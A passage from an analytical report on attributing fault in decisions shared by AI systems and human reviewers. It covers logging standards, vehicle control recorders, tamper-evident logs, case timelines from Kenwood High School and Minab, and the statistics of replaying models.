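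The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, covers human involvement in more detail. It lists three kinds of trigger for a log entry: the system's ordinary operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight. It names a "user override event" as one type of entry and allows users to add notes by hand. It also suggests recording surrounding conditions, such as how many people are using the system. Its traceability provisions require the log to connect related events where risk management calls for it and the technology allows it. A provider could use these provisions to link a recommendation, the reviewer's response and the length of the queue.

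It could also use the same provisions and learn very little about the reviewer. A log built around override events would have no entry for the nurse, who approved. The draft's examples of loggable "decisions" are choices "taken by the AI system", whether alone or "through human-in-the-loop mechanisms", so a system that followed this wording literally would log the nurse's denial as the model's decision. The draft also defines an "AI user" as an organisation or entity that uses AI products, so a user ID could refer to the whole insurer. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German summary, includes user IDs in the context that logs must capture, but only "where privacy permits". The staff codes described earlier are one way to respect that limit.

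The third part of the European series covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. For remote biometric identification, it adds mechanisms to keep manual reviewers independent of one another. Tests for automation bias could give an investigator a baseline. For example, if a provider had found that reviewers using its screen missed a fifth of wrong denials, it would be harder to treat one nurse's failure to catch one as exceptional. But a test done before deployment cannot show whether the bias affected a particular decision.

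There may be little time to improve these texts. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they skip the vote on prEN 18229-1, a proposal to log reviewers' actions in all high-risk systems could miss the first edition even if everyone agreed with it.

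### Audit records for AI agents

Guidance for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, calls for a fuller record of what the AI did. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities from an international meeting of AI safety experts. In its companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability as one of ten principles, meaning that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it works and afterwards.

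The report gives developers and deployers different logging duties. Developers should build logs that capture the agent's inputs, the tools it used and their settings, its outputs and their results. The logs should also include "reasoning traces" of how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own context and protect the logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their separate records consistent.

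For the denied claim, a record of how retrieved information influenced the recommendation would be more useful than anything Article 12 expressly requires. It might show which of the five documents the model relied on when it found no evidence of medical necessity. But a model's account of its own reasoning does not always match what produced its output, so an investigator would still have to test whether adding the letter changed the recommendation.

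The principle provides less guidance on the reviewer. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger", a list that lets users check what an agent did for them without approving every step. A nurse could inspect such a ledger, but there would be no record of whether the nurse did so unless the software also logged the ledger's use. The report treats human oversight as a separate principle, much as the European standards cover it in a separate part.

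Article 12 requires automatic logs but does not mention tampering or the reconstruction of individual decisions. The report's claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails, complete enough to reconstruct an autonomous system's chain of decisions, is therefore a generous description of that article. A Chinese framework quoted in the report comes closer to covering both the AI system and the staff, because it calls for operators of large-model services to log "system and user activities". But it is unclear whether "user" includes an employee who approves an output.

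NIST, the American standards agency, has concentrated its work on AI agents on their security. Bengio and colleagues describe its tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent, its request for information on agent security, and its planned reports on security controls. This work may lead to better logs of attacks, which matter when someone has tampered with a recommendation but are less relevant when a reviewer trusted one that was simply wrong.

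Technical work on identity is more useful for distinguishing the person's actions from the machine's. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the record shows the employee's name for everything the agent does. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, recommends "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves who it is and what the employee has authorised it to do. A draft extension to OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, keeps the employee's and the agent's identities separate throughout the chain of authorisation. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests using a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so the receiving site can confirm they came from the agent.

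In a claims department, logging nurses and AI agents under separate identities would show whether a nurse or an agent pressed "approve". This would be especially useful if nurses had begun using their own agents to clear the queue. It would not show why a nurse approved a claim, or whether the AI's recommendation changed the nurse's mind.

### Who was driving

Vehicle regulators have a clearer way to record who was in control. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways and similar roads. The driver does not have to watch the road continuously but must be ready to take over when the system asks. Each car with such a system must have a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, that logs changes of control and certain safety events.

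The recorder logs when someone switches the system on or off and when the system prompts the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". It also logs when the driver overrides the system, ending automated driving by steering, braking or accelerating. Emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures are logged too. Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where one applies, the reason. For a takeover request, the reason may be the approaching end of the motorway, an unexpected event or a failure to detect an available driver. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version.

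Suppose the recorder in a crashed car shows a transition demand at 14:03:10, a steering override at 14:03:16 and a collision at 14:03:18. The system was driving until the override, and the driver then had control for about two seconds. These records show who was steering at impact, but an investigator would also need the car's speed and position and the road conditions to determine whether the driver could still have prevented the crash. Time stamps in whole seconds may also be too coarse to separate events in a crash. The warning that came 0.2 seconds before the collision in Tempe could have had the same time stamp as the collision.

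Under the regulation, a driver's failure to act also leaves a record. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally brings the car to a stop. The recorder logs the start of that manoeuvre, so an investigator can tell whether the driver took over or did nothing. In the claims department, by contrast, nurses press the same button whether or not they have read the file, so the button press does not show whether they read it.

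| Entry in the car's recorder | Nearest event in the claims department | What remains unknown about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The driver switches the system on | The model starts work on the claim | Whether any person has considered the claim yet |
| The system asks the driver to take over | The claim appears on the nurse's screen | Whether the nurse knew that this claim needed a closer look |
| The driver overrides the system | The nurse rejects the recommendation | Whether the nurse had read the file or was guessing |
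| The driver does not respond and the car starts to stop | The nurse approves without reading the file | Whether the approval reflects any judgement at all |

The car's recorder stores little about the driver's attention. Under Regulation 157, the system must check that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. These checks are meant to establish that the driver is awake and able to respond. The recorder logs a takeover request when a check fails, but it does not continuously record where the driver was looking. An investigator who finds no such request can infer that the system classed the driver as available, but not that the driver understood the situation on the road.

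Even with better sensors, an office decision would be harder to divide than control of a car. The lane keeping system steers while it is active and the driver steers after an override, so each stretch of road has one party in control. The nurse has formal control of the decision from the moment the claim appears, but the model has already determined how the claim is presented. Its recommendation stays on the screen while the nurse thinks, and even if the nurse rejects it, it may have drawn attention to one fact and away from another. CEN defines a transfer of control as a handover of "control points", the parts of a system's interface where someone can intervene. The insurer can log when the nurse gained access to the approve and reject buttons, but it cannot log when the model's influence ended, because there may be no such moment.

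The newer UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, is a closer parallel. It covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep supervising. The system has to monitor whether the driver is still engaged and give a warning if not. Like the nurse, the driver must continuously check a machine that is usually right. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles that need no driver. In a vehicle without a driver, there is no handover to record, and questions about human conduct instead concern the people who designed, maintained and operated it.

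The part of the car rules most worth copying is the separate entry for a person who does not respond. Claims software could close a claim's page after a set time and return it to the queue as "not reviewed", so a nurse who ran out of time would not have to choose between approving and falling behind. This would work only if the quota allowed for returned claims, because otherwise nurses would approve claims just before the time ran out.

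### When the evidence is in someone else's hands

Even if complete logs exist, the organisation that has to explain a decision may not have access to them. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), notes that companies connecting their software to an outside AI service often log what they send and what they get back. Their logs often omit the model version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and any processing of the output before it reached the screen.

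Suppose the insurer in the constructed example bought its claims model as an online service, with retrieval included. The insurer would know that it sent a file of six documents and received the recommendation "deny". Only the supplier's logs would record that the model received five of them. From its own records, the insurer could easily conclude that the model had received the letter but that it hadn't affected the recommendation, or that the nurse should have noticed an obvious mistake. The supplier would not know that the nurse spent 9 seconds on the claim or had a quota of 400.

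The AI Act follows this division of control. Deployers must keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a matching condition for providers. If the supplier hosts the system, the insurer may have no duty to keep the logs that would reveal the missing letter. The Act requires providers to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. This helps if the product gives the insurer a way to collect them, but it does not give the insurer a general right to inspect everything on the supplier's servers.

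The reviewer's actions can fall outside these duties because the retention rule covers logs generated by the high-risk AI system. If the nurse opens documents in the insurer's older claims software, the record of what the nurse opened is in that software, which may not count as part of the AI system. The insurer could then keep every log the Act requires and still delete the nurse's record after a week.

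Yet the deployer must answer to the person affected. Under Article 86, people can obtain an explanation from the deployer, with some exceptions, if a decision based on an Annex III system affects them in a legal or similarly significant way. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. A request to explain the system's role is close to a request for attribution. An insurer subject to this duty could not soundly explain the denied claim without knowing what the retrieval step had left out.

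An insurer that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. An insurer that buys a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system or sells it under its own name. For example, if the insurer replaces the system's retrieval step, it may become responsible for logging a component that the supplier never tested, and the supplier's logs may no longer show what the model received.

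A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. At that point, the insurer could require the supplier to keep each claim's log for as long as patients can appeal or sue, and to hand it over within a fixed number of days. Both companies should attach the same claim number to their entries and synchronise their clocks, or investigators will struggle to match a recommendation with the approval that followed. The supplier should also tell the insurer about each new model version and keep the old one available for testing.

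Without such terms, the insurer may have to ask the supplier for evidence on which the supplier's own liability depends. A court may be able to order the supplier to disclose it, for instance in a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but the supplier can't disclose a log that it never made or has already deleted.

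## Securing the evidence and rebuilding the sequence of events

Much of the evidence about a joint decision is available only for a limited time. If the patient in the constructed case complains five months after the denial, the supplier may be a few weeks from erasing the log of which documents the model received, and it may already have replaced the model. The insurer therefore has to save the remaining evidence before it investigates why the claim went wrong.

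### The first steps after a harm

The most urgent job is to stop automatic deletion. The insurer can suspend it in its own systems and should write to the supplier the same day to ask it to do the same. Staffing programs and email accounts may also delete data on their own schedules, so the insurer should check them as well as the claims software.

Investigators will need more than the denied claim. They will need the nurse's other claims from that day for comparison, and other files that went through the same retrieval software may show that it often leaves out hospital letters. Someone outside the claims department should decide which records to keep, since the managers who set the quota have an interest in the result.

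The insurer also needs a working copy of the system as it was on the day of the decision: claims model 4.2, retrieval software 1.8, the saved settings, and the patient's file with the versions of the documents it then held. Investigators cannot do a replay, which is a rerun of the recorded model on the recorded inputs, if the supplier has retired the model. Preserving the system can conflict with repairing it, because a retrieval step that drops letters may be harming other patients now. The insurer should copy the faulty version, then fix the one in use without waiting for the inquiry to finish.

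Investigators then copy the logs of every organisation that handled the claim. They should ask for whole logs, because selecting the "relevant" lines already decides part of the question. They should record who copied each file and when, and work from duplicates to keep the first copy unchanged. Evidence that only one party holds can itself become a subject of dispute, as the car's data did in Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system.

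Logs from different computers rarely agree on the time. Suppose the model assesses each claim as it reaches the front of the queue, and the two companies' logs contain these entries:

| Event | Insurer's clock | Supplier's clock |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer sends the file | 14:19:50 | |
| The supplier receives it | | 14:20:21 |
| The supplier sends the recommendation | | 14:20:31 |
| The insurer receives it | 14:20:02 | |
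| The nurse opens the claim | 14:20:05 | |
| The nurse approves the denial | 14:20:14 | |

Taken literally, these entries show the nurse approving a recommendation 17 seconds before the supplier sent it. Investigators can correct the times using the messages that passed between the companies. By the recorded times, the file took 31 seconds to arrive, and the recommendation arrived 29 seconds before it left. If both journeys took equally long, the supplier's clock was (31 + 29) / 2 = 30 seconds ahead. The round trip took 12 seconds on the insurer's clock, and the supplier spent 10 of those on the claim, so the messages were in transit for 2 seconds in total and the estimate is off by at most one second. On the insurer's clock, the recommendation left at 14:20:01, and the nurse saw it three or four seconds later at the earliest. Clocks drift, so investigators should calculate the difference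 from entries made on the day of the decision. They should also keep the original times next to the corrected ones, in case someone challenges the correction.

Some entries will still be missing, and the reason affects whether they can be recovered. The insurer never collected the nurse's view before the recommendation, so no search will find it. A log that the supplier deleted on schedule may survive in a backup, and one that the supplier is withholding may still be disclosed in court. If an investigator leaves all of these entries blank, readers may assume that nothing happened at those points.

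### Hash chains

People who receive a log months later will want to know whether anyone has edited it. A hash, the short code computed from a document's contents, can reveal a change to one entry if someone kept the original hash. A hash chain extends this to the whole log by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h₁ = H(r₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the function that computes the hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose a log holds 9,000 records and the denied claim is number 5,000. If a manager later changes "9 seconds" to "90 seconds", hash 5,000 no longer matches its record. If the manager recomputes that hash, hash 5,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

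A manager with full access to the system could recompute all 4,001 hashes in a moment, and the chain would then look intact. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the manager's control, such as the supplier or a regulator, holds a copy of a hash from after record 5,000, because that copy would not match the rewritten chain.

An unaltered hash chain can still contain false entries. Entries will have the wrong name if a colleague was using the nurse's login, and the wrong time if the clock was half a minute fast. Investigators can conclude that the log has not changed since an outside party received the hash, but they have to check each entry's accuracy by other means, such as comparing the login with the staff rota.

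Omissions are also hard to detect. Numbering records consecutively helps, because deleting record 5,000 would leave a gap between 4,999 and 5,001. But an event that never reached the logging software was never numbered, so it leaves no gap. If the nurse had telephoned a supervisor to ask about the claim, the log would have no entry for the call and the chain would still be complete.

### Receipts for decisions

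A record can also be lost by accident before it becomes part of any chain. Software often carries out a decision and writes the log entry a moment later, so a crash in between leaves the decision unrecorded. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested a prototype that addresses this by issuing a signed receipt for each decision. In its strict settings, the prototype reports a decision only after the computer confirms that the record is saved to permanent storage. In its fast setting, it does not wait for that confirmation and marks the receipt "not durable".

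The receipt contains the record's number, a hash that ties it to the original request, and a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. Whoever keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record. If the insurer sent each patient a receipt with the decision, it could not quietly delete the record of the denied claim and say it never existed.

The prototype groups records into batches so that outsiders can check them. For each batch, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing the records, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating this until one hash, called the root, represents the whole batch. It signs the root together with a hash of the previous batch's statement, which links the batches in a chain. An auditor can confirm that a record belongs to a batch of 100,000 by recomputing only 17 steps up the tree, without reading other patients' files.

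Waiting for storage is slow by a computer's standards. On one Apple machine, Beshane measured about 27,000 decisions per second in the fast setting and about 240 in the strict ones, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. This hardly matters for a claims department, where a nurse decides one claim every 72 seconds. If each claim produced one record, 240 records per second would be enough for about 17,000 nurses. A storage fault is a likelier inconvenience. The program stops when it fails to save a record, since carrying on would leave a gap, so a fault would halt the department's work until someone repaired it.

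Beshane sets out the limits of what the receipts prove. The prototype does not check the user's identity, the model's identity or the time supplied by other software. Its operator can suppress records before sealing the batch, or keep two versions of the chain and show a different one to each investigator, unless the investigators compare what they received. Someone who controls the keys, the software and the logs can replace everything. The test used one simple rule for accepting or refusing requests, with no language model or human reviewer, so it measures the overhead of keeping evidence but does not show how the evidence would fare in a real inquiry.

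The prototype stores hashes of most inputs instead of the inputs themselves. This only partly protects patients' privacy, because if a field has two possible values, such as "pay" or "deny", anyone can hash both and see which matches the stored hash. The prompt and the documents also have to be kept in a separate store. With only the hash of the hospital letter, an investigator could confirm that a copy matched the original, but could not recover the letter if it was lost.

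### What happened, what people were shown and what they knew

Once the records are secured, investigators can put the events in order. A single-column timeline tends to mislead because it places facts that one person knew beside the actions of another who did not know them. A reader who sees "letter in file" above "nurse approves denial" easily assumes that the nurse ignored the letter. Investigators can make that assumption less likely by using separate columns for what happened, what each person was shown, and what each person knew.

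Each column needs different evidence. For the first, system logs and camera footage can establish what happened. For the second, investigators rebuild the screen or message as the person received it, including its size, its layout and any parts that were covered. The third column, what the person knew, is the hardest to fill because a message that reached someone's phone may have gone unread. Good evidence includes a reply, a remark made at the time, or an action that makes sense only if the person knew. Later testimony is also evidence, but people who have learned how events turned out often misremember what they knew beforehand. Where there isn't enough evidence, the entry should be "not established".

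In the denied claim, the file held the letter, but the screen showed "deny" and a short summary, so the nurse probably did not know that the letter existed. However, the log covers only this viewing, and the nurse might have learned of the letter while handling an earlier claim from the same patient. A search for the nurse's staff code in the patient's other records would show whether the nurse had handled one.

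### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

A false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows why it matters whether someone who was sent a message knew what it said. The county's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches security-camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student who had been eating Doritos, outside Kenwood High School. According to Allen's account in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025), armed police came, handcuffed him and found only the empty bag.

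The times in the table below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Most of the rest comes from a report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which The Baltimore Banner quoted and summarised in November 2025.

| Time | What happened | What people were shown | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert | The alert went to 15 people: 5 in the school system and 10 in the police department | The school system's reviewers had not yet judged the image |
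| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it | The reviewers saw the image; a cancellation text followed | The reviewers knew that no response was needed |
| Time not published | The principal opened the alert, followed its link to the video, and paused to enlarge the image | The enlarged image, which could distract from the cancellation text | The principal did not know of the cancellation |
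| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | The officer received the principal's report | Whether the officer or the precinct knew of the cancellation is not established |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrived | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Whether anyone on the way knew of the cancellation is not established |
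| After police had cleared the grounds | The principal spoke with police | The cancellation text, still on the phone | The principal now noticed the cancellation |

The model was wrong, and Government Technology reported that Omnilert itself called the alert a "false positive". The cause of the error is less clear. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag. The inspector general found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object, and not to a bag of crisps. The repair depends on which explanation is right, and testing the model on the saved images could help to determine that.

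The school system's reviewers correctly rejected the AI system's alert within two minutes, which is the result people hope for from human review. But an earlier human check may have failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students' complaint alleges that the AI system flagged the bag with 90% confidence and that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded it. No court has tested that allegation.

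Police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, because the alert had also gone to the principal. The school system sends alerts to administrators who have no part in judging them, "for awareness purposes", as Baltimore County Public Schools put it. The principal received a picture of a possible gun and a link to a video, and acted on them. The cancellation came in a separate text. The inspector general found that a person enlarging the image on a phone "could" overlook that text, and the principal reported having done so. The warning also became more certain at each handover. It began as an image for review and reached the first officer as a report of a person with a weapon.

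Omnilert said the system had responded as designed, and the county's superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do". These statements are defensible if the system is meant only to send alerts for people to check. But the design of the notifications, including who gets them and how a cancellation appears, helped put armed officers in front of a student. In this inquiry's terms, the model's error started the sequence, but the main fault was in the conditions of work, which allowed a correct override to have no effect.

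An investigator who had only Omnilert's log would have seen a false alarm that staff caught promptly, because according to the official timeline, nobody took further action in the system after the cancellation at 7:06. The harm appears in phone calls and police dispatch records. The police department's position is especially odd, since one of its facilitators helped to cancel the alert that its officers later answered.

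Administrators are expected to contact the central safety office about an alert. The inspector general's report quotes the principal as saying that they tried to reach safety staff, but the published times do not show whether this was before or after the call at 7:17 reporting the alert. The principal followed the procedure, at least in part, only if the attempt to reach safety staff came first. The phone's call log could show the order.

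The evidence about training is also incomplete. Officials told the inspector general's investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. They also found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and that nobody had received individual training. The principal may have been trained, but without the logs the school system cannot show that it prepared the principal for a cancelled alert. An inquiry should therefore not blame the principal for ignoring training that may never have taken place.

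The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and holding training twice a year. The first recommendation would have made the most difference on 20 October, because there would have been no call at 7:17 if only the reviewers had been on the list. Waiting to alert others until the reviewers finish would prevent many false alarms from spreading, since fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. A principal would want to know immediately about a real gunman outside, but the delay would be short, as the review at Kenwood took two minutes at most.

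Four students, including Allen, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They blame gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it, according to the summary of their complaint in the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*. The complaint also describes an officer telling the students afterwards, "it's the Omnilert". If the quotation is accurate, at least one officer at the scene knew by then that the report had come from the AI system. The lawsuit could bring out the dispatch recordings, which might show when the police learned this and whether anyone then thought to check the alert's status.

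### The school in Minab, 28 February 2026

Outsiders know far less about the decision behind a much worse event, the missile attack on a girls' primary school in the town of Minab on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the same compound.

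Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) draws on 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath, 4 more from funerals, and about 40 public satellite images covering 25 years. According to Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, other images and fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Satellite images show that the school had its own fence and entrances by 2016. Some details remain unsettled. Just Security reports three missiles and at least 165 deaths, while Airwars reports at least two missiles.

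The public has had to rely mainly on leaks for information about the decision itself. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and the targeting data outdated, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still labelled the school as part of the base, and that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly set the coordinates without checking the label against recent images. Unnamed officials attributed the error to old intelligence and human failure, and thought AI was unlikely to have caused it. One source told CNN that officials "knew within days" what had happened and that "it was obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

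The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026 and appears not to have released it by early December. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources saying that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering the usual review of the intelligence. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed an October Bloomberg report that the investigation was nearly finished and that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. If nobody has since ordered the intelligence review, the finished report may not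 explain why the database was wrong.

Outsiders can reasonably conclude that American missiles hit a working school and that anyone who looked at recent satellite images could have seen that the school was separate from the base. The outdated label is a plausible explanation, and several news reports support it, but those reports may share sources. Nobody outside the military can check the explanation against the target file.

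An outdated label does not rule out a role for AI, since software can retrieve the label and pass it on. Just Security raises this possibility for the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, or a similar tool. The software might then have made the label look more reliable than it was, though it would not have created the error. There is no public evidence that this happened. Officials who call an AI role unlikely may be right, but showing that would require releasing records of which software handled the target.

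The same records could fill the columns for what people were shown and what they knew. An officer who saw "military" beside the date of the last check had reason to look further if that date was ten years old. An officer who saw only the label had less warning but still had a duty to verify the target. It also matters whether anyone assessed the first impact before the later missiles struck, or whether the military had fixed all the launches in advance. Researchers cannot answer these questions from satellite images, however many they collect.

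## Testing the model's part

In the constructed case, the insurer saved the model, the retrieval software, the settings and the patient's file, so investigators can rerun the denied claim. They want to know whether the AI system would repeat the error and which component caused it.

### What "the model" includes

When a manager says that the model got a claim wrong, the error could lie in any of five components. Different organisations may control these components, and an error in each one needs a different repair.

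| Component | In the denied claim | A change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Claims model 4.2 | Use the previous version of the model |
| Instructions | The insurer's standing instructions in the prompt | Reword the rule about missing evidence |
| Retrieved data | Five of the six documents in the file | Add the hospital letter |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; any threshold for recommending denial | Lower the temperature or move the threshold |
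| Surrounding software | Retrieval software 1.8; programs that shorten documents or format the output | Run a corrected version on the same file |

Retrieved data and retrieval software have separate rows because either can fail without the other. For example, if a clerk had scanned the letter upside down, software that worked properly might still be unable to read it.

### Replaying the denied claim

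Investigators first restore the recorded model version, settings, full prompt and five documents. They run this unchanged system many times because a language model with a temperature above zero can give different answers to the same prompt. In the constructed case, the system recommends denial in 97 of 100 runs, so the original denial was its normal response to those inputs. If only 3 runs had ended in denial, the original would have been unusual, and investigators would have had to ask why the insurer let chance influence the decision so much.

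They then add the hospital letter to the documents and keep everything else the same, including the model's weights, instructions and settings. With the letter, the model recommends denial in 4 of 100 runs and makes the right recommendation in the other 96. The letter's absence therefore made the difference, and the letter was lost at the retrieval step.

Adding the letter by hand bypasses the retrieval software, so these runs don't show why the software left it out. To find out, investigators run version 1.8 on the saved file. If it returns the same five documents every time, they can look for the reason. The fault may be a setting that a person chose, such as a limit of five documents per claim.

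Adding a sixth document might change the model's decisions, whatever the document contains. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), lists "placebo" histories, which have the same length but inert content, among the changes worth testing. Here the placebo could be an appointment reminder as long as the letter. If denials stayed near 97 with the reminder added, investigators could attribute the letter's effect to its contents.

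Investigators should also test the other components, even after finding one change that prevents the denial. Suppose the insurer instructed the model to recommend denial whenever proof of necessity is absent. Instructing it to flag such files as incomplete instead might also prevent the denial, even with the letter still missing. Both the instruction and the retrieval step would then be causes, and the insurer could fix either. If two faults were each enough to produce the denial, investigators have to change components in pairs.

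These tests are quick. The supplier's system spent 10 seconds on the original claim, so 100 unchanged runs and 100 more for each of five changes would take 100 minutes.

### How sure a hundred runs make one

A hundred runs give an estimate of how often the system would recommend denial, and the estimate has a margin of error. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, which describes software for replaying the work of AI agents, reports such percentages with a Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* in *n* runs, the 95% interval is

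(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives a range of 91.5% to 99.0% for 97 denials in 100 runs, and 1.6% to 9.8% for 4 denials. The ranges are too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation. The missing letter raised the denial rate by 93 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 85 to 96.

Fewer runs would have left the denial rate much less certain. A single replay that ended in denial would be compatible with a true rate as low as 21%, and ten denials out of ten with a rate as low as 72%. Even a hundred runs are too few to measure small effects reliably. If rewording an instruction cut the denials from 97 to 90, the drop would be borderline statistically significant.

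These ranges reflect only the randomness of the runs. They don't account for the possibility that the restored system differs from the one the insurer used on the day, and repeating the runs does not reduce that risk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this without a language model, using a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states of the environment and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the random number generator's position. Once the researchers saved that as well, all 24 matched the original run.

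The insurer can look for such a problem by replaying other claims the nurse handled that day and comparing the results with the recorded recommendations. At a temperature of 0.2, some results will differ by chance. But if replays match the record much less often than they match each other, something is wrong with the restored system.

### What can defeat a replay

If a supplier hosts a model on its own servers and retires it, nobody outside the company can run it. Replaying the claim on the model's successor tests only the successor. Investigators who still have the separate retrieval software could confirm that it drops the letter, but without the original model they could not confirm that the letter would have changed the recommendation.

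Silent updates are harder to notice because the replay appears to work. The comparison with other claims from the same day may expose one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a similar technique of comparing outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. The paper's own method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), which reveals smaller differences than comparing finished text. An insurer that logged those probabilities would have a better chance of detecting a small update.

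Missing documents can also prevent a faithful replay. If the insurer kept only a hash of the letter, or if the hospital has since corrected it, the model will not receive what it would have received on the day. Systems that consult outside services are also harder to replay because those services change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a request to Wikipedia that succeeded in the original run but returned an error for too many requests in the replay. A text log may not be enough to restore such a system. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that hidden state and irreversible actions call for snapshots of the whole environment and the random seeds, the numbers used to start a random number generator.

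*CoRun* (2026) notes that a language model can also give different answers to the same prompt when the user fixes both the settings and the seed, largely because of how servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of the variation. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the likeliest next token, a tiny difference can change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely, and can change all the text that follows. In a close case, a recommendation could depend on how busy the supplier's server was.

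Software can prevent this by performing the additions in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but this is slower. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, among those that offer this "batch-invariant" method. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), when one request that needed a reproducible answer was added to ten ordinary requests, the server's total output fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. *LLM-42* proposes instead to generate text quickly, check it, and redo only the parts that fail.

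Speed matters little when an inquiry replays a single claim. A bigger limitation is that reproducible software makes replays match each other but cannot recreate the original run unless the supplier was already using it when the decision was made. For most past decisions, investigators will have to work with the percentage of replays that produce each result.

Luan and colleagues measured how much difference this variation makes. They collected 536 failures from three systems of cooperating AI agents working on web tasks, and reran them at a temperature of zero. The same failure recurred in 68% of complete reruns, and in 81% of replays in which their software fed the agents the recorded results up to the failing step and then let them continue. They also reran 54 originally successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once. The tasks were long and relied on live websites, so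 a claims model reading a fixed set of documents would probably vary less. Still, an investigator who reruns a denied claim once and gets "pay" has not shown that the system was sound, or that a recent repair fixed it.

### The model's explanation of itself

The claims model's output listed "no evidence of medical necessity" as the reason for its recommendation. The replays support that reason, since the recommendation changed once the file contained that evidence. Without the replays, the stated reason would have been weak evidence of why the model recommended denial. A model that had learned to recommend denial for this treatment regardless of the file's contents could have produced the same phrase, because the phrase commonly accompanies denials in its training text.

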